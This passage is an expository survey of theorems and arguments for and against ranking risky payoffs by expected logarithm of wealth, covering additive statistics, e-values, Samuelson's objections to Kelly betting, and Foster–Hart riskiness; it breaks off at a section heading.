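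Applied to the logarithm of wealth, additivity is a condition on certainty equivalents. If C(f) is the certainty equivalent of f, then for independent payoffs f and h,

C(fh) = C(f) · C(h).

This follows if multiplying two payoffs by the same independent amount never changes how they rank. Since f is as good as a sure C(f), the payoff fh is as good as C(f) · h. Since h is as good as a sure C(h), C(f) · h is as good as a sure C(f) · C(h).

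Mu and colleagues prove that every monotone additive statistic of a bounded variable X is a weighted average of the numbers

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)],

where a may be any real number. The limit at a = 0 is the mean, and the limits at plus and minus infinity are the largest and smallest possible values. If X = log f, then e^(aX) = f^a, so K_a(X) is the logarithm of the certainty equivalent under power utility with exponent a. The person's certainty equivalent is therefore a weighted geometric mean of power-utility certainty equivalents, possibly including some with exponents above 1, which describe people who seek risk. With equal weights on the exponents 1/2 and −1, for example, the payoff (4, 1) is worth √(2.25 · 1.6), or about 1.90.

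The proof treats K_a(X) as a curve in a. Its hardest step shows that if the curve of X lies above the curve of Y everywhere, then X must have at least as high a value as Y. The value therefore depends only on the curve. The curve of a sum of independent risks is the sum of their curves, and a monotone, additive function of such curves must be a weighted average of K_a(X) over a.

Mu and colleagues also give a reason to want additivity. They consider a firm whose agents make independent choices and whose gains add up. After taking logarithms, their result applies to a fund that passes its capital from one manager to the next. The managers' choices can combine badly, meaning that a different combination would have given the fund a better chance of exceeding any given amount. This is impossible if and only if all the managers use the same monotone additive statistic of the log return. Any such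 statistic works, so the argument supports agreement among managers but not the logarithm in particular.

If additivity must hold for all pairs of risks, including dependent ones, only the mean satisfies it. This stronger condition corresponds to full numéraire invariance, under which a person who treats two states alike likewise had to value (4, 1) at 2.

### Why a larger domain leaves only the mean

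Fritz and colleagues keep additivity over independent risks but enlarge the domain, requiring a value for every distribution with a finite p-th moment, for some fixed p of at least 1. For log-wealth, this means every payoff f for which E[|log f|^p] is finite. The only valuations left on this domain are multiples of the mean. If a sure amount must be valued at itself, only the mean is left.

Compare the payoff (4, 1), whose geometric mean is 2, with a sure 1.9. Multiply both by an independent random factor L whose logarithm has a Laplace distribution, with density (r/2)e^(−r|x|). With r = 0.2, there is about a one-in-four chance that L is above 1,000 or below 1/1,000. The payoff (4, 1) · L is then more likely than 1.9 · L to exceed any given amount. By monotonicity, (4, 1) · L has at least as high a value as 1.9 · L. Additivity lets us subtract the value of L from both sides, so (4, 1) is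 at least as good as a sure 1.9.

Fritz and colleagues prove that such a factor exists whenever one log-payoff has a higher mean than another, provided that neither has tails heavier than exponential. The smaller the difference between the means, the more widely the factor may have to vary.

A person with utility −1/x values (4, 1) at 1.6 and prefers the sure 1.9. The argument does not change this preference, because 1/L has an infinite mean, so L is worth nothing to this person, and so are (4, 1) · L and 1.9 · L. In logarithms all three have the value minus infinity, which one cannot subtract. For a person with square-root utility, √L has an infinite mean, so L is better than any sure amount. For every exponent other than zero, some value of r produces a factor whose value is infinite in logarithms. Requiring a finite value for all these factors therefore rules out every K_a except the mean,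 and every average that gives weight to the ones ruled out.

It remains to show that heavier tails don't change how a payoff is valued. Suppose a nonnegative log-payoff had a value above its mean. The sum of enough independent copies would then have a value at least n above its own mean. If we replace the moderate outcomes of this sum by their average and then subtract that average from the whole sum, the remainder still has a value of at least n. But if we count all but very extreme outcomes as moderate, the remainder differs from zero with probability at most 1/n, and its p-th moment is at most 2^(−n). A single distribution with a finite p-th moment lies above the remainders for every n, so its value would have to exceed every number.

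The theorem thus excludes power utility by requiring finite certainty equivalents for payoffs that are worthless or infinitely good under power utility. The domain is defined by a condition on the size of the logarithm, so it already suits the logarithm. A person who thinks L is as bad as getting nothing can reject the domain and keep additivity. Mu and colleagues show that if log-wealth always has tails as light as those of a normal distribution, averages of K_a over a bounded range of exponents are all still allowed. When log-wealth is normally distributed, these averages reduce to its mean plus a constant times its variance, and the constant can be any number.

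### How the variance can survive

The variance can also enter if one changes the monotonicity condition. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, requires aversion to mean-preserving spreads, which are changes that scatter outcomes more widely around the same mean. Together with additivity and the rule that sure amounts keep their own value, this leaves

E[X] − c Var(X), with c ≥ 0,

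if p is at least 2. If p is below 2, the domain includes risks with infinite variance, so c must be zero and only the mean remains.

For log-wealth, this condition is stronger than ordinary risk aversion. An equal chance of 4 or 1 is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 2 in logarithms, but a risk-averse person with square-root utility prefers it to the sure 2, valuing it at 2.25. A positive c also conflicts with the principle that more money is better. With c = 1, an equal chance of 1 or 10 scores about 1.15 − 1.33 = −0.17, below the score of zero for a sure 1, although it never pays less.

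The rule is also not numéraire-invariant. It ranks a sure 2 above (4, 1), because the two have the same expected logarithm. Dividing both by (4, 1) turns the sure 2 into (1/2, 2) and (4, 1) into a sure 1, which reverses the ranking.

### Preferences that look only at the distant future

*A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (Luenberger, 1993) starts from preferences over infinite, deterministic sequences of wealth. The main assumption is that only the tail of a sequence matters, so changing wealth in any finite number of initial periods never affects the ranking. Luenberger extends these preferences to random sequences by considering what happens with probability one, and does not need the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

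If returns are independent and have the same distribution in every period, a zero-one law implies that any number computed from the tail of the wealth sequence takes a single value with probability one. The growth rate is one such number, so there is no uncertainty to average over.

Luenberger first considers "simple" utility functions, which use a function of wealth in period n. Under suitable conditions, the resulting utility depends only on the expected logarithm of the one-period return, whatever the function. For example, if wealth grows at rate m, its square root grows at rate m/2 in almost every history, so a larger m still gives a larger square root of wealth in the distant future. Square-root utility leads to a different choice only when one takes expected values, because these give weight to a few very lucky histories.

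Luenberger's "compound" utility functions also depend on the variance of the log return. One can determine this variance from the tail of a single history. If σ is the standard deviation of the log return, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that log-wealth keeps departing from its trend by about σ√(2n log log n) after n periods, however many early periods one ignores.

In the cash-and-stock market, both assets have a growth rate of zero. Wealth held in cash never changes, while wealth held in the stock rises above a million times its starting value, and falls below a millionth of it, infinitely often. A person who looks only at the tail of each wealth sequence can tell the two apart and prefer the cash.

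So this route yields the expected logarithm only for some tail preferences, and it requires an infinite horizon and returns whose distribution never changes. The main assumption gives no weight to the periods that matter to a retiree who will spend the money within thirty years.

### An axiom that assumes growth maximization

Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out axioms for ergodicity economics, a programme that the physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues began in 2012. They hold that people maximize the growth of their wealth averaged over time. Lawson considers preferences over wealth processes, which give a person's wealth at each date in each state, and assumes that these preferences are complete and transitive and favour more money. He adds versions of the continuity and independence axioms. The last axiom, ergodicity, requires a person to rank processes by the long-run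 value of

(f(x_t) − f(x₀))/t,

where x_t is wealth at date t and f is some transformation of wealth. Lawson's theorem concludes that the person ranks processes by the expected value of f(x_t), and that this equals the long-run growth of f.

The ergodicity axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it already ranks choices by growth. The choice of f then depends on how wealth changes. If random changes over a short time have typical size b(x) when wealth is x, the right f has a slope proportional to 1/b(x), provided that the average drift of wealth has a matching form. If the changes are proportional to wealth, f is the logarithm. If they have the same size at every level of wealth, f is linear, and if b(x) = x^γ for some γ other than 1, f is a power of wealth. The calculation resembles Bernoulli's equation du = k dx/x, but it uses the behaviour of wealth instead of satisfaction.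 It still allows power functions, but for other kinds of wealth process.

The other axioms cause a more serious problem. Lawson's independence axiom mixes amounts of wealth, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's mixes probabilities. Suppose that at some date there are two equally likely states, and three processes are worth (2, 1/2), a sure 1 and (1/2, 2). They have the same expected logarithm. An equal mixture of the first and third is a sure 1.25, while an equal mixture of the second and third is (0.75, 1.5), with a geometric mean of about 1.06. Because the first two processes tie, Lawson's axiom requires these mixtures to tie as well, but the sure 1.25 has the higher expected logarithm. Lawson remarks that the axiom seems to restrict the effect of diversification, and for the expected logarithm it rules out that effect altogether.

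Ranking by long-run growth violates the continuity axiom too. For three processes that grow at 2%, 1% and 0%, the axiom requires some mixture of the first and third, with a positive share in the first, to be worse than the second. But if an investor puts even a thousandth of the money in the first process and leaves it there, that part eventually dominates, and the total's long-run growth rate is 2%.

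Lawson's first three axioms lead to a ranking that is linear in wealth, like expected wealth. He then replaces wealth x with an increasing function f(x). This can change the preferences, although he argues that it does not. For example, an equal chance of 4 or 1 has a higher mean than a sure 2.25 but a lower expected logarithm. The axioms therefore do not characterize the expected-log ranking. The logarithm comes from combining the ergodicity axiom with proportional changes in wealth.

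### Evidence that stays optimal on partial data

Larsson and colleagues measure evidence against a hypothesis with bets that cost 1 and have an expected payoff of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call the payoff an e-value. Koning reads an e-value of 20 as a rejection at the 5% level, because 1/20 is 0.05.

A researcher who expects a particular alternative to be true can choose the e-value with the highest expected utility under that alternative. If utility is logarithmic, that e-value is the likelihood ratio.

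Suppose that only part of the data has arrived, and the researcher values the unfinished bet at its expected payoff under the hypothesis, given the data so far. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) prove that a researcher with logarithmic utility who had planned to collect only this part would always have chosen a bet that pays exactly this value. They also prove that no other utility function in a broad class has this property.

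In one example study, a fair coin decides whether the researcher makes an observation. The observation has two possible results, which are equally likely under the hypothesis but have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 under the alternative. The coin toss is not evidence, since it has the same probabilities under both. A risk-averse person who could bet only on the coin would therefore keep a sure 1. The table shows the best e-values for the whole study.

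| Utility | No observation | First result | Second result | Value after the coin calls for an observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| log x | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −1/x | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

With square-root utility, the measured evidence moves to 0.89 or 1.11 after an uninformative coin toss, because the researcher shifts money to the outcome that will be followed by a good bet. The square-root investor in the earlier two-period example did the same. With logarithmic utility, the evidence stays at 1 until an informative observation arrives.

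The proof uses g(R), the best e-value when the likelihood ratio is R. The likelihood ratio for partial data is the average, under the hypothesis, of the ratios that may still occur. If x and y are equally likely to be the final ratio, the unfinished bet is worth the average of g(x) and g(y), while the best bet on the partial data pays g((x + y)/2). These must agree for all x and y, so g is a straight line, which implies that the utility of a payoff w is log(w + c) for some constant c. Koning and van Meer assume that marginal utility becomes infinite at zero, which makes c zero. This excludes a bettor with logarithmic utility who also has money outside the bet.

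The property must hold for every way data can arrive. If the observations are independent, as in repeated tosses of one coin, power utilities also satisfy it. Their best e-value is a multiple of a power of the likelihood ratio, and this power splits into a separate factor for each toss. Similarly, for changes of unit, independent rescaling allowed the whole power family, and only dependent rescaling singled out the logarithm.

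The property is useful to a researcher who may have to stop early and wants the interim report to match what a shorter study would have reported. It matters less to someone who will look at the data once. In an example by Koning and van Meer with 100 normal observations, the standard test detects an effect with 91% probability. The log-optimal sequential test detects it at some point with only 79% probability, even though it uses the true effect size.

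Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, construct a more extreme case, which they call unrealistic. If the alternative is true, their e-value exceeds 100 with at least 99% probability, but its expected logarithm is minus infinity, so by that measure it is worse than not betting.

### Unit independence for divergences and portfolios

Vecer's result on pricing rules, mentioned earlier, has a similarly short proof. The rules choose state prices by minimizing a divergence, which measures how far the prices q are from the probabilities p:

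p₁f(q₁/p₁) + … + pₙf(qₙ/pₙ),

where f is convex and has a continuous derivative. Setting f(x) = −log x gives the relative entropy of p with respect to q, and f(x) = x log x gives the reverse.

Vecer needs only markets in which the probabilities themselves are consistent with the asset prices. Every such rule then selects q = p when the dealer calculates in cash. Let a stock return Lᵢ in state i. For the rule to select the same prices when the dealer calculates in shares, calculus requires that

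Lᵢf′(Lᵢ) = A + BLᵢ

in every state, for some constants A and B. In other words, the points with coordinates L and Lf′(L) lie on one line. Any three positive numbers can be returns of the stock in some market of this kind, so xf′(x) = A + Bx for every positive x. Integrating gives

f(x) = A log x + Bx + C.

The last two terms never affect the choice, and convexity makes A negative unless the logarithm drops out altogether.

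Testing the condition takes a market with at least three states, because two points always lie on a line. Suppose a stock returns 1/2, 1 or 3/2 with equal probability. When prices are calculated in cash, both entropy rules price a dollar in the middle state at 33.3 cents. When prices are calculated in shares, the logarithmic rule gives the same price, but the rule with f(x) = x log x gives 36.3 cents. The theorem covers only smooth divergences, so it does not rule out other kinds of pricing methods.

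Campbell and Wong (2025), in *A Mathematical Study of the Excess Growth Rate*, reach the logarithm by measuring the benefit of diversification. For assets with returns Rᵢ and portfolio shares πᵢ, they consider the gap

φ(π₁R₁ + … + πₙRₙ) − (π₁φ(R₁) + … + πₙφ(Rₙ))

for a general function φ. They show that the logarithm is the case in which the gap does not depend on the unit, so that multiplying all the returns by one constant leaves it unchanged. In the half-and-half mix of cash and stock, the gap is about 0.059 whether the stock doubles or halves, because the two pairs of returns differ only in scale and order.

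For a power function, multiplying wealth by a constant multiplies the utility gap by a power of that constant. The condition excludes power functions by assuming that a change of unit leaves utility differences unchanged, the same extra assumption that Bernoulli's comparison of ducats with half-ducats needed.

### Routes, axioms and domains

The first row gives the earlier finite-state theorem for comparison.

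| Route | Main conditions | Domain | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numéraire invariance | Complete, transitive, monotone and continuous; unchanged by any positive rescaling | Positive payoffs, finitely many states, no given probabilities | Expected logarithm, with weights that act as probabilities |
| Mu and colleagues | Monotone; additive over independent risks | Bounded log-wealth | Averages of power-utility certainty equivalents, in logarithms |
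| Fritz and colleagues | The same | Log-wealth with a finite p-th moment, p ≥ 1 | Expected logarithm |
| Whitmeyer | Additive over independent risks; averse to mean-preserving spreads of log-wealth | Log-wealth with a finite p-th moment, p ≥ 1 | Expected logarithm, minus a multiple of its variance if p ≥ 2 |
| Luenberger | Only the tail of a wealth sequence matters | Infinite sequences with repeated returns | A function of the expected logarithm, or of its mean and variance |
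| Lawson | Ranking by long-run growth of f; independence for mixtures of wealth | Wealth processes | The logarithm if changes are proportional to wealth, but it conflicts with other axioms |
| Koning and van Meer | The best e-value stays best on partial data | Smooth concave utilities, all ways in which data can arrive | Logarithmic utility |
| Vecer | Selected prices do not depend on the unit | Smooth divergences, all finite one-period markets | Logarithmic divergence |
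| Campbell and Wong | The gap does not depend on the unit | Benefits of diversification measured by a function φ | Logarithmic gap |

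## Is long-run growth a reason to have these preferences?

The growth theorems suggest a shorter route to the expected-log ranking than any set of axioms:

1. With probability one, an investor who maximizes the expected logarithm eventually gets ahead of anyone who keeps using a strategy with a lower growth rate, and stays ahead.
2. A person should prefer the strategy that ends up ahead.
3. A person should therefore rank payoffs by their expected logarithm.

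Step 1 is a theorem about investors who reinvest everything and know the probabilities. Step 2 is a claim about what people should want, and the economist Paul Samuelson disputed it for more than four decades. Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because they concern strategies for repeated investment. Even if both are right, they give no basis for ranking payoffs that occur only once, such as the possible outcomes of a lawsuit.

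### Samuelson's coin

Samuelson (2011, first published in 1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, rejected the belief that choosing the highest geometric mean at every stage maximizes or nearly maximizes expected utility over a long sequence. In his example, as given in Fight Finance's teaching sheet *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages*, a coin flip turns each dollar staked into $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability, so the arithmetic mean is 1.5 and the geometric mean is √(2.7 · 0.3) = 0.9.

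Someone who stakes everything in each of n rounds has an expected wealth of 1.5^n times the initial amount, but will have 0.9^n times that amount after equal numbers of wins and losses. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 4 × 10^17 times the initial amount, and the typical outcome is about 0.00003 times it. More than half of the expected wealth comes from sequences with at least 90 wins, which have a combined probability of about 1.5 in 10^17.

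The growth-optimal stake is about 42% of wealth, which gives a geometric mean of 1.10. The table compares it with staking everything on the same tosses.

| Rounds | Chance that the 42% stake is ahead | Expected wealth, 42% stake | Expected wealth, staking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 83% | 6.7 | 58 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 190 million | 4 × 10^17 |

A risk-neutral person, whose utility is wealth itself, looks only at the last two columns. A stake of f multiplies expected wealth by 1 + f/2 in each round, so staking everything is best over any number of rounds. A longer horizon makes the 42% stake more likely to be ahead, but also makes it worse by this person's standard. After 100 rounds, its expected wealth is about two billion times smaller than that from staking everything.

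Samuelson argued that a risk-neutral person can accept the growth theorem and still have no reason to change strategy, though he was not recommending that anyone stake everything. He accepted the theorem himself. In a 1979 article, *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, he wrote that he acts on his own tastes for risk and that an investor who maximizes the mean log will beat him "with odds that go to one".

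### Why a lead in the limit does not settle the choice at any date

Step 2 resembles the undisputed principle that a strategy should be chosen over another if it pays more in every state. Under the growth theorem, the log-optimal investor eventually stays ahead in all histories except a set with total probability zero. But the round after which this happens varies from history to history and has no upper limit. At any date fixed in advance, the rival has a positive probability of being ahead, so the principle does not apply.

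Expected utility weighs each of these histories by how much better off the rival is. As the horizon lengthens, the histories become less likely, but the rival's advantage in them can grow faster than their probability shrinks, as it does with Samuelson's coin when utility is linear.

An investor might instead prefer whichever option is more likely to be ahead when the money is needed, but such preferences can be cyclic. Suppose three options have payoffs of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) in three equally likely states. The first is ahead of the second in two states, the second is ahead of the third in two, and the third is ahead of the first in two. Samuelson warned that "no slave can serve two independent masters" when he discussed maximizing probabilities as a rival axiom system in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963).

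### Tom, Dick and Harriet

The objection does not depend on risk neutrality. In letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors, Tom with utility √x, Dick with log x and Harriet with −1/x. Ziemba (2016) calculates how much each would stake in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, assuming that a coin toss turns each dollar staked into $4 or $0.25 and cash earns nothing. Tom stakes everything, Dick half and Harriet 2/9, about 22%.

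The table gives each person's certainty equivalent for one round at each stake, starting with a wealth of 1. The certainty equivalent for n independent rounds is that number raised to the n-th power, so each person's best stake is the same at every horizon.

| | 22% stake | 50% stake | 100% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet (−1/x) | 1.111 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Dick (log x) | 1.179 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Tom (√x) | 1.214 | 1.406 | 1.563 |

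If Dick persuades the others to copy him, each of them loses the equivalent of 10% of their wealth in every round, and these losses accumulate. Over 100 rounds, Harriet values her own plan as highly as a sure 37,600 times her initial wealth, but she values Dick's no more than keeping her money in cash. Yet Dick has about a 96% chance of finishing ahead of her and a more than 99.9% chance of finishing ahead of Tom.

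A defender of the growth argument can fairly object that Harriet's judgment depends on events that practically never happen. Over 100 rounds, more than half of her expected disutility from Dick's stake comes from histories with at most 20 wins, which together have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. But less extreme preferences don't necessarily favour Dick's plan either. Under the bounded utility function x/(1 + x), both plans have an expected utility close to 1 after 100 rounds, but Harriet's is higher (0.99998 against 0.9991).

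Not all long-run probabilities favour Dick. His chance of having lost money after 100 rounds is about 0.04%, while Harriet's is less than one in a million. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) study gamblers who want the best chance of reaching a target return after finitely many bets. The paper shows that the best strategies match those of people with constant relative risk aversion, whose degree depends on the trade-off between the target and the chance of reaching it. A long-run goal can therefore lead to power utility as well as to the logarithm.

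### The log-normal approximation

By the central limit theorem, the logarithm of wealth is close to normally distributed after many independent rounds, so wealth itself is approximately log-normal. This suggests a shortcut. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the log return in one round. If wealth were exactly log-normal, a person with power utility of exponent a would have the certainty equivalent

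exp(n(μ + aσ²/2)),

and could choose among strategies by looking only at μ and σ².

Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, rejected this shortcut. The central limit theorem describes typical histories, in which the proportion of wins approaches one half as the number of rounds grows. But Tom's expected utility comes mostly from histories in which about 80% of the tosses are wins, however many rounds there are. The normal approximation is poor for histories so far from the average, and the resulting error compounds.

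For Tom's full stake, the log-normal formula multiplies expected wealth by 2.61 per round, when the true factor is 2.125. After 100 rounds, it overstates expected wealth by a factor of about a billion. If Tom can borrow, his best stake is still 100%, but the value the formula assigns grows without limit as the stake approaches 4/3 of his wealth, where a single loss would leave him with nothing. The error is small for Harriet, whose best stake is 22.2% and comes out as about 21.7% under the formula.

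Ziemba states the more general objection that the limit of expected utility as the horizon grows is not itself an expected utility. He answers it using Luenberger's preferences over infinite sequences of wealth, which avoid the objection only by giving no weight to a person's wealth at any finite date.

### Utility of wealth or utility of growth

Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, defended the growth criterion more carefully than in the three-step argument. In passages that Ziemba quotes, he maintains that a portfolio that eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead forever surely "does better" in the long run, but adds that it need not be right for an investor with a finite life and imminent spending needs. He also accepts that if the utility function for final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, the expected utility of the log-optimal strategy does not approach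 the best available.

His positive case changes what stays the same. If a person has a fixed utility for the growth rate achieved, instead of for final wealth, the log-optimal strategy is the best one in the limit. Suppose this utility is −e^(−r), where r is the average log return over n rounds. Since r = (1/n) log W for final wealth W and an initial wealth of 1, the person is maximizing the expected value of

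−W^(−1/n).

This is power utility with exponent −1/n, which approaches the logarithm as n grows. With the $4 or $0.25 coin, such a person would stake 22% for one round (the same as Harriet), 45% for ten rounds and 49% for a hundred.

The mathematics is sound, but it makes a person's attitude to final wealth depend on how long the wealth took to earn. Raising growth from 5% to 6% a year adds about 10% to final wealth over ten years and about 61% over fifty, yet both improvements raise utility by the same amount. This may suit a fund manager whose clients look at annualized returns, but someone saving for retirement needs the money to buy the same things however long it took to accumulate.

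### Ziemba's reply

Ziemba concedes nearly all of Samuelson's points. He agrees that maximizing expected log is optimal only for logarithmic utility, and that heavy losses remain possible over any horizon. He illustrates such losses with a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an expected return of 14% and a winning probability between 19% and 57%. The simulation compares a bettor who stakes the growth-optimal amount with a "half Kelly" bettor, who stakes half as much. Both start with 1,000, and the simulation is run 1,000 times.

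| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Highest final wealth | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs ending above 500 | 916 | 990 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Full Kelly betting doubles the median and gives a real chance of a hundredfold gain, but it also raises the chance of ending with less than the starting amount from 4.6% to 13%. Either column could be better for a particular person, and knowing which strategy grows faster doesn't help them decide.

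Ziemba also argues that the method has many valuable applications. He points to successful investors who used it or seemed to, though he admits he has no direct proof that George Soros and Warren Buffett did. A list of successes is weak evidence for a risky strategy because it leaves out people who bet the same way and failed.

### Long series of favourable bets

Samuelson's 1963 article began with a colleague who refused a single coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100, but was willing to take a hundred of them. Samuelson replied with a theorem: "no sequence is acceptable if each of its single plays is not acceptable." The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to.

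Many people do not meet that condition. Suppose each dollar below the colleague's present wealth counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ · 200 − ½ · 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth ¼ · 400 + ½ · 100 − ¼ · 500 = +25, so he accepts them. This is consistent, because after winning the first bet he would take another. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Stephen Ross found that people with a wide class of risk-averse utility functions will accept a long enough series of favourable bets.

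Ross's result supports the colleague's choice, but not the logarithm. The stakes in such a series are fixed, so gains add instead of multiplying, and the utility function in the example is not logarithmic. If winnings are reinvested in full, anyone with power utility who would refuse a bet once would also refuse a longer series of it. Harriet, for example, values a full stake on the $4 or $0.25 coin at 0.47 for one round and at 0.47^n for n rounds.

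### A contest that lasts one round

One argument for the log-optimal payoff does not depend on the long run. In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011, first published in 1980), Bell and Cover consider two investors who each have one unit of wealth and invest once in the same market. Before investing, each may exchange the unit for a lottery that pays at least zero and has a mean of at most 1. The investor who ends up with more wealth wins.

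An investor who buys the log-optimal portfolio without first entering a lottery can easily lose this contest. A rival can buy the same portfolio but accept a 1% chance of losing everything in return for about 1% more wealth the rest of the time, and so finish ahead 99% of the time. Bell and Cover's solution is for the investor to multiply their wealth by a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and then buy the log-optimal portfolio. A rival can then win at most half the time, using any lottery independent of U.

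The proof needs only the relative-return relation. Let g be the log-optimal payoff and f the rival's payoff, including any lottery. The rival is at least level when U ≤ f/g. Given f/g, this has a probability of f/(2g), or 1 if f/g exceeds 2. Averaging gives

P(f ≥ Ug) ≤ E[f/g]/2 ≤ 1/2.

Ramdas (2026), in *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization*, proves a converse. In a convex set of payoffs, a positive payoff g has this guarantee against every other member only if E[f/g] ≤ 1 for every other member f. This is because a rival can hold g with only a small share moved into f, and f/g is then nearly always too small for the cap at 2 to matter. The contest therefore selects the same payoff as the relative-return relation.

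Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extend the result to several periods and to every game in which a player's reward is a non-decreasing function of the ratio of the two players' final wealths. The log-optimal portfolio is best in all of these games, although the best lottery depends on the reward function. They conclude that there is essentially no conflict between good short-term and long-run performance.

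This is true for someone who cares only about the ratio. Samuelson's investors care about what their own money will buy, so Harriet gains nothing from being ahead of Dick if both are ruined. A reward based on the ratio is also numéraire-invariant, so the game already includes the condition that a critic of logarithmic utility would reject.

A person with logarithmic utility should not play the winning strategy, because the geometric mean of U is 2/e, about 0.74, which makes drawing the lottery as bad for them as losing 26% of their wealth. Ramdas notes that Bell and Cover declined to recommend the lottery in practice. The guarantee also requires that the rival not see U. A rival who sees it can arrange to have U + 1/4 whenever U is at most 3/2, and nothing otherwise. This costs only 3/4 on average and wins three quarters of the time.

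### Avoiding bankruptcy without a utility function

Foster and Hart (2013), in *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness*, ask how much wealth a person needs before taking a gamble, whatever their tastes. For a gamble g with a positive mean and some possible loss, their measure of riskiness is the wealth R that satisfies

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

For Samuelson's bet of $200 against $100, the equation becomes (1 + 200/R)(1 − 100/R) = 1, which gives R = 200. The table shows what happens to someone who always takes such a bet, with stakes kept in fixed proportion to wealth.

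| Wealth when the stake is $100 | Factor after a win | Factor after a loss | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $112.50 | 2.78 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| $200 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $400 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

A person with square-root utility would accept the bet with just over $112.50. If they kept accepting such bets in proportion to their wealth, that wealth would shrink towards zero with probability one. Foster and Hart's earlier work shows that someone who always has at least R before accepting a gamble avoids this fate, whatever sequence of gambles comes along. (Ziemba says that Tom, who stakes everything on the $4 or $0.25 coin, will eventually go bankrupt. In fact Tom is exactly at the boundary: his growth rate is zero, and his wealth swings ever more widely without settling at zero.)

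The 2013 article derives the measure from four axioms for a wealth requirement:

- It depends only on the possible gains and losses and their probabilities.
- Doubling the gamble doubles it.
- Smaller gains or larger losses raise it.
- If someone has exactly the required wealth for a gamble, and would have exactly the required wealth for each further gamble that might follow, the requirement for the whole sequence is the same as for the first gamble.

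Suppose a gamble to win $200 or lose $100 requires $500 under some such measure. If a win leads to a gamble that requires $700 and a loss leads to one that requires $400, the whole sequence still requires $500.

Foster and Hart prove that every measure satisfying the axioms is the wealth at which some person with constant relative risk aversion of at least 1 would be indifferent to the gamble. Logarithmic utility gives the lowest wealth requirement. Harriet's relative risk aversion is 2, so she would need $400 for Samuelson's bet. Less risk-averse power utilities do not give a measure that satisfies the axioms, because they are finite at zero wealth. With square-root utility, a large enough prize makes a gamble acceptable to anyone who can cover the loss, so raising the prize further cannot reduce the required wealth.

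The logarithm is thus the minimum level of caution for anyone who wants protection against every possible sequence of gambles. Harriet also has that protection, as does someone who never gambles. The rule does not determine which of several acceptable gambles to take.

### Is Kelly betting "about" logarithmic utility?

Two posts on the forum LessWrong give opposite answers. *Why Bet Kelly?* argues from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms that people should maximize expected utility, so if the Kelly stake is right for someone, the reason must be that their utility is at least approximately logarithmic. It treats a high growth rate, a high geometric mean and a good chance of finishing ahead as side effects that matter in themselves only in a contest that rewards them.

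The post then shows how repeated bets can matter within expected utility. Suppose money is useful up to a million dollars and worthless beyond that, and two even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning are still to come. An extra dollar now adds $1.44 to the expected useful amount if the person has less than $250,000, 96 cents between $250,000 and $750,000, and 64 cents above that. The value of current wealth therefore follows a curve instead of a straight line up to the cap, and the post finds that with many more bets the curve looks much like a logarithm.

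How much this helps depends on the final goal. For Tom, the expected square root of final wealth stays proportional to the square root of present wealth, however many independent bets are to come, so future opportunities do not make his utility logarithmic.

*Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* raises a different difficulty. Its author does not know their own utility function, but knows they want to be able to repeat their actions without risking ruin. Suppose a stock gains 50% or loses 40% with equal probability. Its mean return is 5%, but an investor who keeps all their wealth in it loses money in the long run, while one who keeps a tenth of their wealth in it makes money. An investor can learn not to put everything in the stock without using a utility function.

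In the discussion of that post, the strongest argument for the growth side is about selection. Kelly bettors eventually get ahead of rivals with probability one, so evolution or market competition should produce agents that behave like them. Under the right conditions, this is a reason to expect such behaviour, but it doesn't give any particular person a reason to want what those agents want. A population that always stakes everything may even have a higher expected number of descendants than one of Kelly bettors, with those descendants concentrated in a few very lucky outcomes.

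The posts disagree less than their titles suggest, since the second also states that "Kelly is maximising log utility". "Kelly is optimal" can be a theorem about growth, which is true whatever anyone's utility is. It can also describe someone with logarithmic utility, for whom the Kelly stake is best even if they bet only once. Or it can be advice to everyone, but then Tom and Harriet need a reason to change their preferences, and neither the theorem nor the description gives them one.

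Markowitz's more limited advice is easier to defend. He holds that a cautious investor should not take more risk than the portfolio with the highest expected log return, because the extra risk brings more volatility in the short run and almost surely no more growth in the long run. Harriet can accept this, since her stake is well below Dick's. Tom can reject it without making a mistake about probabilities, but he has to be willing to give up a nearly certain fortune for a tiny chance of a much larger one.

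## Do people's choices obey the axioms?

No theorem about growth can prove that Harriet's tastes are mistaken, but she and Dick might each change their tastes after seeing the consequences. Two cases show what a person with logarithmic utility has to accept, and experiments and market data show how closely people's choices match logarithmic utility.

### Income from outside the bet

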